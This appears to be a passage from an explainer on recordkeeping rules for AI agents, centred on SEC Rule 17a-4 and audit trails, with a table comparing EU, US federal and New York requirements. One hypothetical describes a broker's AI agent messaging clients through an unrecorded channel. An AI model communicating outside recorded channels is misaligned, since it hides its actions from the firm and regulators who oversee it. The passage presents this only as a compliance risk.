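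An audit trail is still only as reliable as the controls that protect it. If J. Smith can edit the trail as well as the record, he can remove his own name. Figuera and other designers of tamper-evident logs propose an independent witness to every entry, which the rule does not require. But companies can meet the rule with ordinary storage products, and it has worked for records that firms create in enormous numbers.

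Rule 17a-4 also generally requires an outside company that maintains a broker-dealer's records to file an undertaking with the SEC on access to them. Broker-dealers must keep many of the records for three years and others for six, and keep them all easily accessible for the first two. A customer negotiating with an agent vendor could borrow these terms even though the SEC has no authority over bracket purchases.

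The SEC can punish a firm for missing records without proving that the records concealed other misconduct. In December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to preserve employees' business messages, including some on WhatsApp. A broker whose AI agent messaged clients through an unrecorded channel could be punished for the same failure.

The rule covers specified business records, not everything an AI system generates. If a broker's agent places an order and emails the client, the firm must keep the order record and the email, but the rule does not list the model's private reasoning.

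### What each instrument asks for

| Instrument | Content | Reasoning | Integrity | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | For high-risk systems, events relevant to risk and monitoring | Not mentioned in Article 12 | No signature required by Article 12 | At least six months, for logs under the company's control |
| Product Liability Directive | Relevant evidence that a court orders a party to disclose | No general duty to record it, but a court could order disclosure | No required log format | No set period for logs, though liability usually lasts ten years |
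| Justice Department memorandum | Human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions, and what the system did | No required record | A "reliable account", by any suitable method | No set period, but prosecutors may question zero data retention |
| New York request | How firms document agents' actions and consumers' consent | How firms document it and keep it as evidence | Whether firms can tell an agent's action from a user's | No set period in the request |
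| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Specified broker-dealer records, including orders and business communications | Not listed | Unalterable storage or a complete audit trail | Three or six years for many records |
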